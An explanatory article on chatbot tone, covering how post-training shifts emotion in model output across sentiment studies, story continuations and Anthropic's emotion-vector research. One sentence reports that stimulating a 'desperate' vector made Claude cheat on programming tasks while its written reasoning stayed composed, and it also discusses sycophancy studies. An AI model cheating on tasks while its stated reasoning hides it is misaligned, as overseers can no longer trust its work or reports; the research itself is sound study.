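# Does safety fine-tuning make chatbots uniformly upbeat, and how does their tone go wrong?

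## What do tone, safety fine-tuning and tone calibration mean?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that companies first train to predict text and then train further to hold helpful conversations. Every reply has an emotional tone as well as content. Many users find the tone relentlessly cheerful, and a popular explanation is safety fine-tuning, the training meant to keep a model from doing harm.

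Testing that explanation requires clear definitions, because people use "too cheerful" for several different faults and "safety fine-tuning" for two very different amounts of training. "Tone" means the emotion a reader hears in the text, whether or not the model feels anything.

### One message, three replies

Suppose a user types, "My dog died this morning." One chatbot answers, "Oh no! But what amazing memories you two must have! There are so many pups out there waiting for someone like you!" Another answers, "Burial and cremation are the usual options. Most veterinary clinics can arrange either." A third answers, "I'm so sorry. The house must feel wrong today. If you want to talk about your dog, I'm glad to listen, and I can help with the practical side whenever you're ready."

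Only the last reply has a fitting tone. The cheerful reply is an example of *incongruent positivity*, which is well-meant positivity that dismisses, minimises or is unrealistic about a person's distress. The flat reply isn't too positive and its information is useful, but its tone would equally suit a question from someone who wasn't distressed.

Three terms help distinguish these faults. *Average tone* is the mean pleasantness of a model's replies over a set of prompts. *Emotional range* is how much the emotion in its text varies between situations. A *tone mismatch* is a reply whose emotional tone does not fit the situation. Adding a second user, who has just landed a job, shows why one term is not enough. In this example, each reply has an invented pleasantness score from −1 to +1, and the range is the gap between the two scores.

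| Assistant | Reply to the death | Reply to the new job | Average tone | Emotional range | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheerful | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 | The death |
| Always flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Fitting | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.2 | 1.2 | Neither |
| Reversed | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.2 | 1.2 | Both |

The fitting assistant and the reversed one have the same average tone and the same range, although the reversed one is cheerful about the dog and gloomy about the job. Finding a mismatch therefore means scoring each reply against its own situation. The average also depends on the prompts. A chatbot that mostly gets requests for recipes and birthday speeches will have a high average tone, which may be appropriate.

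### Valence and arousal

Readers notice how intense a reply is as well as how pleasant it is. Psychologists often place emotions on two axes, following a model that James Russell published in 1980. *Valence* runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and *arousal* from calm to intense. *The Confrustion Constellation* presents a version in which happiness has positive valence and high arousal, anxiety is negative and high, sadness is negative and low, and contentment is positive and low. The cheerful reply about the dog is wrong on both axes, because its words are too pleasant and its exclamation marks make it too intense.

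The two axes are easy to confuse in measurement. *There is no happiness in positive affect* explains that a well-known variant of the model rotates the axes by 45 degrees, so that its "positive affect" runs from excited to sluggish. A chatbot that went from excited to quietly content would score lower on this scale without becoming any less pleasant.

### Warmth, cheerfulness and sycophancy

Cheerfulness is high valence, usually with some arousal. *Warmth* is expressed friendliness and care, so a sad reply can also be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. They made models warmer by increasing expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns, informal language and validation, all of which could appear in a letter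 of condolence.

Something similar shows up inside one model. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's earlier models, write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity. An *emotion vector* is the pattern characteristic of one emotion concept, a direction in the model's activations. When a user wrote that everything was terrible, the "loving" vector became active before and during the reply. This is only one example, but it shows a way to measure affection without cheer.

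*Sycophancy* means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of truth or of their own interests. It concerns what a reply endorses, so a cheerful assistant can avoid it by warmly telling a user that their bridge would fall down, and a solemn assistant can still be guilty of it. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied manner and agreement independently in an experiment with 224 participants. The assistant was either complimentary or neutral, and it either shifted its stance towards the user's or kept its own. Shifting made the complimentary assistant seem less authentic and less trustworthy, but made the neutral one seem more authentic and more trustworthy. This difference would be hard to explain if manner and agreement were the same thing.

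Agreement and flattery are also distinct. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes echoing a user's false claim from agreeing with a true one, and treats exaggerated praise of the user as a third behaviour that can accompany either.

Ordinary readers do not separate these concepts neatly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked people to read conversations and rate the chatbot. The researchers found three factors in the ratings, which they named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In the study that established the scale, the correlations between these factors ran from 0.27 to 0.62. Enthusiasm is thus a distinct part of what people perceive as sycophancy. Participants tended to like it, whereas obsequiousness put them off. Warmth and sycophancy can also rise together. Ibrahim and colleagues' warmer models endorsed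 users' false beliefs more often than the originals did. So a complaint about a "sycophantic" chatbot may be about its tone, its honesty or both.

### How developers make an assistant

Fine-tuning starts with a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. It continues documents and has no particular habit of answering people. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Given the message about the dog, such a model might continue it as a forum post, a short story or an advertisement for a pet crematorium, in whatever tone suited that document.

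*Post-training* is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, was fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, was fine-tuned on about a million, mostly generated by other models. This stage can already change the model's tone directly, because if the examples begin with "Certainly!", the model's answers will too.

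In *preference training*, people or other models compare two whole answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a separate *reward model* learns from these choices to score answers. The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the compared pairs. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify. That makes it an obvious place to look for changes of tone, since if raters prefer supportive answers, the model can learn to be supportive without anyone writing a rule.

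A penalty limits how far the model can drift. In the usual form of RLHF, training maximises

reward = r(x, y) − λ · KL(new model ‖ reference model)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, usually the model after SFT. The number λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Training can still favor a brighter tone if it raises the score by more than the added penalty.

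Many training recipes add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program tests whether a mathematical answer is right or code runs. These tests don't measure tone, so any change in tone at this step is a side effect. Developers can also combine this step with preference training. For example, the final training round for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used both checkable problems and preference-based reward models, so style affected the reward again.

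*Character training* deliberately shapes a model's manner. The large companies publish little about their methods, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) described a full version in *Open Character Training* and applied it to three small open models. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas. A teacher model answered prompts while playing the persona, the student model answered the same prompts without it, and DPO trained the student to prefer the teacher's answers. The student then generated 12,000 self-reflections and conversations with itself, in character, and was trained on those. The statements for the humorous persona include a commitment to finding some levity even in serious topics, which would encourage the wrong tone in a reply to the dog message.

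The *system prompt* comes last. It is text that the developer places before the conversation, and users normally do not see it. It does not change the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but it can change the tone completely. Lambert's example is an instruction to answer everything in the style of a pirate.

This order is a simplification. Leading models go through many rounds of training, and in some recent recipes, developers train several specialist models and then distil them into one. An outsider cannot tell from a finished product's replies which step produced its tone.

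### The narrow and loose senses of safety fine-tuning

*Safety fine-tuning* in the narrow sense means harmlessness training, which uses examples and judgements to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and take care with risky ones. The term can also refer loosely to all of post-training.

The loose sense goes back to the early days of RLHF, when making models both helpful and harmless was a popular use of the method. Developers have used similar language. In a passage that Lambert quotes, Anthropic described character training for Claude 3 as part of its "alignment fine-tuning process", which it said turns a predictive text model into an assistant. In 2023 users complained of "too much RLHF" when Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. Lambert thinks it inaccurate to blame the method for such failures, because the balance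 between caution and usefulness came from the developers' guidelines for the training data, and system prompts also played a part. He adds that the idea of post-training as mainly a safety measure has faded.

People who say that safety training made chatbots chirpy usually mean safety training in the loose sense. They are complaining about exclamation marks and pep talks, and harmlessness training in the narrow sense doesn't obviously require either. Maiya and colleagues' models refused in caring, sarcastic, casual and poetic voices to say where to buy steroids. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, and these refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Tone can therefore change while harmlessness stays about the same. Neither experiment rules out that harmlessness training, as companies do it, also changes tone.

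### What calibrated tone would be

When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 per cent of the time. By analogy, *tone calibration* means that the emotion in a model's replies changes with what the situation calls for, in the right direction and by roughly the right amount.

The tone a situation calls for may differ from what the user feels. Lambert imagines a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. His warmer sample reply says that this sounds stressful, suggests one quick practice run and choosing one or two main points, and then recommends rest. The user's state is unpleasant and highly aroused, so the reply acknowledges the unpleasantness and lowers the arousal. Mirroring the panic would match the user's emotion but wouldn't help. Mirroring also fails with happy users. Someone thrilled to have put all their savings into one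 stock needs a sober and probably kind answer.

Chatbot designers can ask for understanding, concern and mirroring separately. In Rehani and colleagues' first study, some chatbots were told to understand the user's viewpoint, some to express concern for the user's well-being, and some to resonate with the user's feelings, which is the only one of the three instructions that amounts to mirroring.

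A user who writes "My dog died this morning, can you email my boss that I won't be in?" probably wants one sentence of sympathy and a short email. But people differ in how much comfort they want from a machine, so most messages have more than one well-calibrated reply.

### What would confirm or refute the claim

To test whether training makes chatbots uniformly upbeat, researchers would compare a base model with its post-trained version on the same prompts, from bereavements to good news. The claim holds only if the post-trained model's average tone is more positive, its emotional range is narrower, and its replies to grave messages are pleasant. To show that safety fine-tuning in the narrow sense is responsible, researchers would also need to compare two versions of a model that differ only in their harmlessness training.

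Several results would count against the claim that safety fine-tuning makes chatbots uniformly upbeat. If the base model is already just as positive, the cheer comes from the text it was trained on. If average positivity rises after fine-tuning but grave messages still get sad replies, the model has become more upbeat, but not uniformly so. If the range of tone narrows around neutral, the model has become flat, which users might well dislike for different reasons. A fall in average positivity would contradict the claim.

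One Anthropic finding gives some support to that last possibility. Post-training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the activation of the vectors for "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and decreased that of high-intensity ones such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". This is hard to reconcile with a general push towards cheerfulness, though it concerns only one model's internal activity. Anthropic also found that stimulating the "desperate" vector could make the model cheat on programming tasks while its written reasoning stayed composed, so activations are an unreliable guide to how a reply sounds.

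Comparing the text itself is also difficult because a base model does not reply to messages by default. Researchers have to give it a frame, such as a transcript to continue, and that frame introduces its own tone.

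## Does training make a model's writing more positive, or only flatter?

One way around this difficulty is to have a base model and its post-trained version finish the same text. Researchers first did this with single sentences, mainly to look for prejudice, and the post-trained models usually completed them more favourably. Work from 2026 used whole short stories and found that post-training instead led to much less anger and surprise and much more neutral narration.

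### Sentiment towards named groups

The early evidence comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes training one of Anthropic's first assistants on two kinds of human judgement. For helpfulness, crowdworkers gave the model ordinary tasks and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the worse reply.

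To look for bias, Bai and colleagues gave their models sentence openings about racial and religious groups, such as "The Atheist man was very". They placed each opening in a short exchange in which a person asks for help finishing a sentence and the assistant cheerfully agrees. A separate sentiment model then scored the completed sentences. The main effect was that the RLHF models' sentences tended to be "much more positive" than those of plain language models, whichever group they described. Bai and colleagues found it harder to tell whether the differences between groups had changed. The main text shows the scores only in a chart, without an exact size for the shift.

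The scoring was also crude. It used DistilBERT, a small language model trained on film reviews to classify sentiment. One completion described an atheist as critical of religious dogma and keen to base his ethics on reason and observation. It scored very near zero, which Bai and colleagues thought questionable. Words such as "skeptical" and "critical" are probably more negative in film reviews than in descriptions of a person's beliefs.

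A year later, Meta published figures in *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that introduced its second generation of open models. The researchers used BOLD, a collection of 23,679 prompts from English Wikipedia. Each prompt is six to nine words long and mentions, for example, an actress, a religion or a political ideology. They scored each prompt and its continuation together with VADER, a program that uses a dictionary of emotional words to rate how positive or negative text is, from −1 to +1.

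The scores for race, gender and religion cover 11 groups and four model sizes. The chat version scored higher than its base model in 42 of the 44 comparisons. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the average rose from 0.34 to 0.50 for Islam, from 0.20 to 0.50 for Sikhism, from 0.28 to 0.44 for male actors and from 0.34 to 0.43 for African Americans. The score fell only for Hispanic and Latino Americans, from 0.52 to 0.49 in the largest model and from 0.42 to 0.39 in the second largest.

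The scores did not consistently become more uniform. The gap between the most and least favourably described religions shrank from 0.22 to 0.08 in the largest model, but grew from 0.16 to 0.31 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Nor was every subject described favourably, as most of the scores for fascism were below zero.

Instruction tuning hardly changed the scores of two open models from other developers, MPT and Falcon. Averaged over the four racial groups, MPT went from 0.34 to 0.33 and Falcon stayed at about 0.35, while the smallest Llama 2, which is the same size, rose from 0.35 to 0.47 when Meta turned it into a chat model. ChatGPT's scores were close to neutral for race and religion, between 0.15 and 0.21, but for actors and actresses they were 0.55 and 0.65, higher than those of any Llama 2 model. Meta's researchers had no base version of ChatGPT to compare, so these scores can't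 show how training changed it. Still, they make it doubtful that training brightens every assistant's tone in the same way.

These results are limited evidence about whether chatbots are too cheerful. A sentence can be favourable to a person without being cheerful. For example, "The widow was very brave at her husband's funeral" praises the widow but is sad. More importantly, nobody in these tests is talking to the model about their own life. A model could respond to a bereaved user with proper sadness or with exclamation marks, regardless of how respectfully it describes religions.

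Removing hostile text can also raise average sentiment, even if the rest becomes no more cheerful. In a separate test, Meta's researchers used prompts about 13 minority groups. Between 17 and 33 per cent of the largest base model's continuations were toxic, depending on the group, while the chat version produced almost no toxic ones. This difference may explain some of the rise in the BOLD scores. Some of the rise may also be deliberate, since a few of the instructions Meta used in its safety training asked for answers that were "positive in nature".

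### Emotion in continued stories

Stories give a model more room to show emotion, and a classifier can sort that emotion into kinds instead of placing it all on one scale. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took this approach with OLMo, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate versions as well as finished ones. They used four versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, all with the same pretraining: the base model, the model after SFT, the model after DPO, and the final model, which had also gone through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

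The researchers cut human short stories at 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent of their length and had each model version write the rest five times per cut. They used the real remainder of each story as the human comparison. Of the stories, 3,023 had appeared in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019, 230 came from Tell Me a Story, a collection in which recruited writers worked from set prompts, and 100 came from StoryStar, a website that publishes stories without editorial review.

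A classifier then gave each sentence one of 28 emotion labels, which the researchers grouped into families. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. "Surprise and curiosity" also includes confusion and realisation. "Warmth" includes joy, love, caring, gratitude, admiration and approval. The classifier had been trained on Reddit comments, so the researchers retrained it on literary sentences labelled by GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. The table gives the percentage of sentences in each family for the *New Yorker* stories.

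| Emotion family | Human | Base model | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.0 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 45.1 |
| Fear and anxiety | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Other | 7.3 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 7.5 |

In the last column, the final OLMo model wrote slightly fewer warm sentences than the human authors did and slightly more sad and fearful ones, so post-training doesn't appear to have made it cheerful. The clearer difference is in neutral narration, which made up 45 per cent of the final model's sentences and 29 per cent of the humans'. Conflict fell to well under half the human level, and surprise fell to about three-fifths of it.

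The average tone probably became less unpleasant than the base model's, if only because so much anger disappeared. Conflict, fear and sadness together make up 51 per cent of the base model's sentences and 29 per cent of the final model's. A single sentiment score would therefore tend to rise, much as it would with the Llama 2 sentences, and a researcher who had only that score might report that training had made the model's writing more positive.

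The steps after SFT are the most informative, because the researchers prompted the model the same way throughout. Over these steps, the three unpleasant families together rose from 28 to 29 per cent, and warmth rose by about one point. Surprise and curiosity halved, while neutral narration rose by ten points. On this evidence, the later stages of OLMo's training made its fiction calmer and plainer but not much more pleasant. Anthropic similarly found that post-training damped the "enthusiastic" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

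Li and colleagues also measured something close to emotional range. They add the share of conflict to the share of surprise and curiosity, and call the sum *affective charge*. In the human text it was 41 per cent for *The New Yorker*, 27 for Tell Me a Story and 23 for StoryStar. In the final model's text it was 21, 20 and 17. The gap between the highest and lowest shrank from about 18 points to about 3, even though the model was given at least 40 per cent of each story and told to keep the same tone.

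The flattening went beyond emotion. Human writers tend to linger on one subject and then jump to another, so the researchers also measured how unevenly a story moves between topics. This unevenness was 22 per cent lower in the final model's *New Yorker* continuations than in the originals. Style varied about half as much from one story to the next as it did in human writing. A reader who finds a model's fiction dull may therefore be reacting to its pacing or sentences as much as to its emotions.

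### How solid the result is

The base model and the later versions received different prompts, which complicates the comparison. The base model was given only the opening of a story, which it continued, while the others received a chat-style instruction to act as a fiction writer and bring the story to its conclusion. Li and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they gave the base model a similar instruction as plain text. For *The New Yorker*, this lowered the base model's affective charge from 79 to 69 per cent, while the SFT model's was under 37 per cent. The instruction explains perhaps a quarter of the original gap between the two models. For the other two collections, it made almost no difference.

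The drop from 47 per cent conflict may overstate how much real anger post-training removed. Li and colleagues suggest that the base model reproduces emotionally heightened writing from the web, but it produced much more conflict than humans only with *The New Yorker*. With Tell Me a Story its share was 12 per cent against 11 for humans, and with StoryStar both were about 10. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 500 words in only 12 sentences, or some 40 words per sentence, while the human authors averaged about 16. The researchers used a setting that makes word choice more random than usual, which may have caused the base model to ramble. Because the classifier assigns one emotion to each sentence, it produced only about 12 labels for each of these continuations.

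The classifier also makes many mistakes elsewhere. Choosing among four categories, it matched GPT-5.5's label for 66 per cent of test sentences. Li and colleagues argue that such errors make human and model text look more alike than they are, so the true gap should be at least as large as the measured one. In their simulation, errors at the observed rate shrank a gap of 20 points to about 10. The argument is sound if the classifier errs in the same way on both kinds of text, but they acknowledge that their instruments were trained mostly on web writing, so it may classify model prose differently.

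A sentence with no emotional words can still move a reader. In the right story, "She hung his coat back on its hook" could be the saddest line on the page, and literary writers often rely on this kind of restraint. Li and colleagues found that the model's sentences expressed less emotion on the surface. They had no readers judge the continuations and make no claim about quality, so their results don't establish whether people felt less when reading them.

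The stories are also not enough to show how an assistant talks to its users, because fiction is written in its author's voice, while advice is addressed to the person asking. A model may write flat narration and still open its replies with "Great question!" It is also unclear from the study whether harmlessness training contributed to the muting, because the researchers did not vary the training data or examine it closely enough to link specific parts of it to specific effects.

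### Did OLMo end up further from human writing?

Li and colleagues make a stronger claim about the *New Yorker* results. They write that post-training over-corrected, leaving conflict, surprise and neutral narration each further from the human level than in the base model. Their figures support the over-correction but mostly contradict the claim that all three ended further from the human level.

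The base model's share of conflict was 26.7 points above the human level, and the final model's was 12.3 points below it. For surprise and curiosity, the base model was 11.5 points above the human level and the final model was 8 points below. Only neutral narration ended slightly further from the human level than it began, going from 15.5 points below in the base model to 16.4 points above in the final model.

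One way to summarize the table is to count how many sentences in every hundred would need a different label to match the human proportions. The count is about 38 for the base model, 12 after SFT, and 21 for the final model. OLMo's mix of emotions was closest to that of human writers after SFT. It then moved away as neutral sentences accumulated, though the final model was still closer than the base model.

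This matters for an objection that Li and colleagues consider, that "flattening" might be another name for good editing, since editors also cut melodrama and smooth out erratic prose. Their first reason for rejecting it, that the final model was further from human emotion than the base model, largely fails. Their second is that the final model missed the emotional level of *The New Yorker*, which is professionally edited, by 20 points of affective charge, against 6 or 7 for the other collections. That reason still holds, because if post-training taught a model to edit like a professional, its endings should have resembled the professionally edited stories most closely.

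### The same test on other models

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other families of open models, using only a base model and a finished one from each. These figures show the affective charge of the *New Yorker* continuations, as a percentage of sentences. The human figure differs between rows because the researchers compared each model with the stories it had continued.

| Model | Human | Base model | Post-trained model |
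|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 32 billion parameters | 41.0 | 79.2 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 41.0 | 67.6 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37.2 | 68.4 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 33.1 | 55.1 | 32.8 |

Post-training lowered affective charge in every model family and for all three collections of stories. OLMo dropped to half the human level, but Qwen, Llama and Gemma finished within about two points of the human authors. For those three, post-training did little more than remove an excess of conflict and surprise.

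On the less literary stories, the three models' affective charge stayed above the human level. Llama was the extreme case, as its charge hardly changed on either collection. After post-training it was still about 56 per cent, more than twice that of the human writers, so readers would be unlikely to call its continuations muted.

The post-trained Llama wrote more neutral narration than the *New Yorker* authors, 38 per cent against 31. Gemma was nearly three points above them, and Qwen was within a point. So there is some sign of extra neutrality outside OLMo, but far less than OLMo's 16 points, and the severe flattening looks like a feature of one training recipe. In every family, though, the base model writes heated prose and post-training cools it.

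### Finished models compared with people

Many recent studies don't include a base model. They compare text from finished models with text by people, which can show that a model is unusually positive but not that post-training made it so. Several of these studies do find positivity, especially when what happens in the text is left to the model.

*Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) represents stories as networks of characters linked by their relationships. In model-written stories, these relationships were friendlier on average. Characters on good terms formed close-knit groups, and hostile relationships were sparse compared with those in human-written stories. These findings concern plot more than the narrator's tone, but a story with few enemies will usually read as pleasant.

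*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites work by Tian and colleagues that found model-written stories have uniformly high valence and low arousal compared with human writing. The low arousal agrees with the OLMo result, but the high valence seems not to. This may be because Li and colleagues gave their models a human story to finish, so a human author had already chosen its troubles. The researchers expect larger effects when a model writes freely.

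Descriptions of invented people fit this explanation. Researchers ask models to imitate these *personas*, for example to simulate an opinion survey. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports that the descriptions became more positive as the model supplied more of the detail. The sentiment analysis didn't include human-written descriptions for comparison, so it doesn't show how far the models' descriptions differ from what people would normally write.

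The personas' answers can be upbeat as well. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared such answers with those of real people and found that the models used words like "harmony", "freedom" and "support" more often, and words like "violence", "corruption" and "failure" less often. The researchers call this a "Pollyanna Principle" bias and think it makes the answers less credible on subjects that involve conflict. Of all these findings, this comes closest to a tone mismatch, because the models used pleasant words where real respondents were talking about violence. But the models were speaking as someone else, and the method only counts words, so "we need freedom from violence" would score as positive for "freedom" and negative for "violence".

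Not every comparison finds a large difference. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) used VADER to score the sentiment of sentences in that dialect by people and by three models. The human average was 0.135. Gemma scored 0.146 and Llama 0.160, which the researchers consider fairly similar to the human figure. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored much higher, at 0.260.

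*CASPER in the Machine* (2026) also complicates the claim that models' writing is emotionally flat. It compares characters in human stories with those in stories by models from four families, and finds that the models' characters are more likely to be "dynamic", meaning that they change during the story. The researchers conjecture that this is because models tend to write characters whose feelings shift noticeably. This need not conflict with the OLMo result. A character can go from lonely to loved in a story that contains hardly any anger, and if most of a model's characters change in that same way, each will seem dynamic but the stories will still seem alike.

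Academic writing contrasts most sharply with the fiction results. In *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI*, Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown (2026) gave models about 500 words from each of 8,290 human texts of six kinds, then compared the models' next 500 words with the human author's. They used an emotion classifier trained on Reddit comments, the general version of the one Li and colleagues adapted to literature. These are their percentages for academic texts.

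| Writer | Neutral | Approval | Admiration | Optimism | Disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human academics | 88.6 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 84.1 | 16.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 73.0 | 20.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 71.2 | 21.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 65.5 | 31.7 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Here the models are less neutral than people, mostly because they express more approval. GPT-4o expressed approval almost four times as often as human academics. GPT-5 Mini, from the next generation of OpenAI's models, was much closer to them, though it still did so about twice as often. The classifier's "approval" label can include writing that few people would call chirpy. It rated one emphatic and rather pompous GPT-4o sentence, which praises "a necessary shift" that can "strengthen our collective resolve" against looming dangers, as 99 per cent approval.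 It rated a cautious human sentence about frost in shrubland as 97 per cent neutral.

The academic and literary results together suggest that models drift towards a middle register. Human authors wrote neutrally in 29 per cent of their *New Yorker* sentences and 89 per cent of their academic ones. OLMo was neutral in 45 per cent of its *New Yorker* sentences, and the four models in the academic comparison were neutral in 66 to 84 per cent of theirs. If that pattern is real, the same tone would seem muted in a short story and gushing in a journal article. An average positivity score would not show that models vary their tone too little between genres.

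For now this is a guess, drawn from two studies with different models and differently trained classifiers. Mansfield and colleagues' collection also contains fiction, so researchers could test part of the guess by running one classifier on stories and articles from the same model. Testing whether post-training causes the drift would also require text from the matching base model.

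## Can training make a model gloomy or distressed instead?

Two studies from 2026 compared base and post-trained models in conversation, rather than in writing stories or journal articles, and both found that post-training made the models less cheerful. Anthropic's study of emotion vectors found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted towards gloom and away from enthusiasm. The other study found that post-training made open expressions of despair more common in Gemma 3, an open model from Google.

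### Reading emotion just before a reply

Anthropic derived its emotion vectors from stories based on 100 premises, such as a neighbour wanting to install a fence or a student learning that a scholarship application has failed. For each of 171 emotions, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories per premise, or 1,200 in total. Claude was instructed not to use the emotion word or its synonyms, so it had to convey gloom, for example, through actions, dialogue and setting.

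The researchers averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one. Finally, they removed the patterns that varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues, because those patterns had sometimes triggered the emotion vectors for reasons unrelated to emotion.

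To test a prompt, they took the activation at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply begins, and compared it with each vector:

reading = (a · v) / (‖a‖ ‖v‖)

Here a is the activation at the colon and v is the emotion vector. Their cosine similarity is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they point in opposite directions. Readings at the colon predicted readings during the reply, so they give some idea of the tone the model is about to produce.

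The researchers used the same vectors for the base model and the post-trained one. This assumes that the "gloomy" direction still represents gloom after post-training. Anthropic thinks the consistency of its results supports this assumption, but it did not measure whether the directions had changed.

### What rose and what fell

These are the average readings over all the test prompts for some of the emotions.

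| Emotion | Base model | Post-trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Gloomy | 0.002 | 0.033 | +0.031 |
| Reflective | −0.004 | 0.026 | +0.030 |
| Sad | −0.002 | 0.025 | +0.026 |
| Serene | 0.019 | 0.041 | +0.022 |
| Empathetic | 0.035 | 0.050 | +0.015 |
| Cheerful | 0.014 | −0.010 | −0.024 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.006 | −0.021 | −0.027 |
| Exuberant | 0.009 | −0.019 | −0.028 |
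| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

A change of 0.03 or 0.04 is large relative to the base model's 171 readings, which all lie between −0.028 and 0.035.

Anthropic describes the shift as one towards lower valence and lower arousal. The lower valence shows in the rise of "sad" and the fall of "cheerful". The lower arousal explains why "serene", "peaceful" and "thankful" rose although they are pleasant, and why "spiteful" and "impatient" fell although they are unpleasant. "Anxious" and "tense" are exceptions because they are high-arousal emotions that also rose, though only from below zero to about zero.

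In both versions of the model, "empathetic" had the highest reading and "sympathetic" the second highest. "Gloomy" ranked twelfth in the post-trained version, so it was present but not dominant. This mixture would suit consoling someone better than celebrating with them.

### Why it looks like one general shift

Anthropic divided its prompts into neutral questions and challenging ones, which were emotionally charged or put psychological pressure on the model. The correlation between the 171 readings before and after training was 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for challenging ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the emotions had kept their relative positions exactly. Training therefore preserved much of the base model's profile but altered it more on the challenging prompts.

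They then compared how much each emotion had risen or fallen on neutral prompts with how much it had changed on challenging ones. Largely the same emotions rose and fell in both groups, with a correlation of 0.90, though the changes were somewhat larger on the challenging prompts. This suggests that post-training caused a general shift rather than teaching the model to adjust to each situation, for example by raising gloom for a lonely user but not for someone with a neutral question.

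A general shift of this kind changes a model's average tone but not necessarily its emotional range. If the tone scores of its replies to good and bad news go from +0.8 and −0.4 to +0.6 and −0.6, the model is gloomier, but its tone varies as much as before. Its replies to bad news may improve while its replies to good news get worse.

However, the correlation compares averages over two groups, and averages can hide how a model adjusts to individual prompts. Anthropic also designed the prompts around situations that only AI assistants face, so the same shift might not appear when users write about weddings or new jobs.

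### Two replies before and after training

In one of the challenging prompts, the user tells the model that it is the wisest AI they have ever met and basically perfect, and asks how it receives this. The base model replied that it was flattered but not perfect, and that it was always learning. The post-trained model thanked the user for the kind intent, but said the praise wasn't accurate and "actually makes me a bit uncomfortable". The post-trained model had lower readings for "jubilant", "exuberant" and "ecstatic" than the base model, and higher readings for "brooding", "sullen" and "gloomy".

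Both replies turn down the compliment, so they differ mostly in tone. The base model sounds pleased and modest, while the post-trained model sounds blunt. Someone seeking flattery probably needs the blunt reply, but a user who only meant to be kind might find it cold.

The darker tone is easier to defend in another example, where a user has stopped talking to most people and wants the model to approve. The base model wrote that it was honoured by the user's trust and raised a concern about isolation, but ended by suggesting that they keep up their "special connection". The post-trained model said directly that it was concerned and called cutting off family a warning sign. Its readings were lower for "elated" and higher for "weary" and "gloomy", while "loving" and "empathetic" were high in both versions.

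When asked how it felt about Anthropic retiring it, the base model introduced itself as an AI assistant created by Anthropic to be helpful, harmless and honest. It had presumably learned this from text by or about chatbots. Some of the cheerfulness that post-training removed may therefore have come from older assistants, whose tone is now part of the text that new models learn from.

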